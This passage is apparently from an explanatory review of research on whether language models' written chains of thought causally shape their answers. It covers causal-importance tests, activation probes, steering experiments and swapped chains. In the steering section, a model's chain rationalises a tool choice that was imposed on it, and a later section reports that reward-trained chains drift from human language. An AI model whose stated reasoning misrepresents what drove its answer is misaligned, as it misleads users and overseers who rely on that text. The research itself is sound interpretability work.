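Yu and colleagues then trained another copy of the model on each task with the same reward but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote first was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than the cut chains because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to an unusual interruption. Writing helped on only some of these tasks, and the outcome reward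 alone didn't make the model rely on its text.

For some puzzles the model seems to have missed a better method. The researchers chose eight tasks with low scores and first trained the model on explanations written by a stronger model, without the final answers. After 64 examples and the same reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but reached 50% to 63% with larger sets of them. So the model could use written steps on these tasks, but the outcome reward hadn't led it to find them.

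Adding causal importance to the reward made the chains affect the answers more, but accuracy stayed about the same. So a model can learn to depend on its text without getting better at the task. High causal importance also doesn't prove that a model is deliberating, because a model that traces back from the goal in writing needs its text too.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall in many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that often need several steps.

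The researchers tried to predict the model's final answer at points throughout each chain by training a probe on its activations, interrupting the model and making it answer, and asking another language model whether the text so far had reached a conclusion. They call a chain performative if the probe and the forced answers reveal the final answer well before the text does.

On the recall questions, the probe could often predict both models' answers almost from the start, though the text continued as if the answer were still undecided. To measure this, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader of the text improved at predicting the answer as the chain went on. A difference near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

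| Model | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's text therefore tracked its activations, while GPT-OSS's text tracked its own less closely. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 also reached their answers later on the recall questions, probably because they had stored fewer of the facts and had more to work out.

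A model that gives an early answer may still have deliberated. It could have compared the options in its first few forward passes, as the chess network may do when it compares two moves. The result shows only that the model didn't need the later text to choose. For a question such as what a country's capital is, the model may have had nothing to compare.

Phrases that signal a change of mind appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found a large shift in the predicted answer, so they are less likely to be merely stylistic. But the researchers got inconsistent results when they checked whether the shift coincided with the phrase, so the phrase may not mark when the model reconsiders.

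### A choice made before the first word

Some models seem to lean towards a choice before they write anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the choice between calling an external tool, such as a function that changes a speaker's volume, and replying without one. They trained linear probes on activations from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, taken just before the first word of the chain of thought. The probes scored above 0.9 at separating the two choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

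To see whether this early signal affects the choice, they steered the models towards or away from a tool call while the models ran. They report that steering reversed the model's choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. At the strongest settings, with written reasoning, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering by a similar amount in an unrelated direction reversed no choices.

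The text often changed to justify the new choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the change, it considered the same problem in its chain of thought but concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

These results are good evidence that a chain of thought can rationalise a choice that something else caused, but weaker evidence that the model had already decided before it wrote. The researchers applied the change both at the start and throughout the writing, so it could also have influenced each later step. The early probe agreed with the one at the end of the chain just over 80% of the time, so the writing may have changed the outcome in the remaining cases. Whether a suitable tool exists is also often obvious from the request, unlike the answer to a long mathematical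 problem.

### Evidence that the text matters

Sullivan and Koller trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school arithmetic with outcome rewards, then tested whether the models used their chains of thought by replacing each chain with a different one. The swap lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 0.84 to 0.92 in the Qwen models, roughly 0.6 to 0.7 in the Llama models, and 0.3 to 0.5 in the Gemma models. The answer's probability rose as the researchers supplied more of the original chain, a tenth at a time.

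The models' answers therefore depended heavily on the written chain. Part of this may be copying, since a chain for an arithmetic problem usually ends with the result, and a swapped chain gives a different one. The chain would still matter if the model copied the last number but needed the earlier lines to reach it, which fits the gradual rise.

This, along with the advantage that writing gave in many of Yu and colleagues' tasks and DeepSeek-R1's behaviour on hard science questions, makes it implausible to dismiss written reasoning altogether. The text tends to matter when the model can't reach the answer without it. We would also expect this from the reward, which favours one chain over another only if they lead to different answers.

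None of these experiments directly tests a written comparison. Cutting a chain short removes everything after the cut, and replacing it changes every step, so neither alters only the result for a rejected candidate.

### Whether to call it reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argue that people shouldn't treat the text a model writes before its answer as reasoning. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), they recommend the neutral term "intermediate tokens". Models learn from text by people thinking aloud, so we should expect their output to sound like thought whether or not it works like thought. An outcome reward doesn't check that any step is valid. Researchers have also found that models can learn to solve problems from traces whose contents are wrong or belong to other problems.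 Palod and colleagues, who work with Kambhampati, reported in 2025 that the length of a chain is an unreliable guide to the difficulty of the problem.

In practice, a fluent chain of reasoning could make people trust an answer that it doesn't support. This could happen in cases like the tool-calling example, where the altered chain reads like an honest attempt to work out what the user wanted.

One reply is that "reasoning" needn't imply that a model thinks as people do. The functional sense requires only that later results depend on intermediate ones, and the swapped chains suggest that some models meet at least part of that standard. Kambhampati and colleagues are right that a chain's style can't show that it meets the standard, but a chain could still meet it.

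The argument from wrong traces shows only that a model can benefit from text that isn't valid reasoning when a person reads it. The model may still store useful intermediate results in that text, in a form that people can't follow. Sullivan and Koller prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an outcome reward sets no limit on how far a model's writing can drift from human language. In their experiments with Llama and Gemma models, it was harder for other models to guess the answer from the chains of reward-trained models than from the chains of models trained to imitate written solutions. The reward-trained models' answers still depended on their chains.

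So a chain of thought may affect the answer without meaning what it appears to mean. This supports Kambhampati and colleagues' advice not to take the text at face value, but it also counts against any claim that the text has no effect on the answer.

### Searching or wandering

Even a chain that affects the answer may compare candidates badly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that current models don't explore systematically. A systematic search takes only valid steps, covers the necessary possibilities, and doesn't repeat them needlessly. They found chains that broke the rules of the problem, explored the same option repeatedly, or reached conclusions that didn't follow from what the model had explored.

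Such a model can do well on small problems and fail badly on larger ones, because a small chance of overlooking the right branch at each fork compounds, as errors do over the many cells of a Sudoku board. A depth-first program may take a very long time, but its accuracy doesn't decline in this way, because it records which branches remain and returns to each of them.

More recent work gives some reason not to judge exploration by how often a model writes that it is reconsidering. In Zhang and colleagues' study, training raised the model's use of "Wait" from 0.3 to about 5.7 times per solution. But inserting such words into the untrained model's solutions by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. In one of Yang's experiments, training halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually", while accuracy stayed the same on problems that the model finished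 both before and after training.

Training can also narrow the range of approaches a model uses across attempts. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' untrained model began in 15.6 different ways on average, and their trained model in 3.2. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems, while the untrained model with the trained model's choices inserted solved 67.5%. This mixed system kept more of the untrained model's variety, and some of the problems it solved needed an approach that the trained model had almost stopped using.
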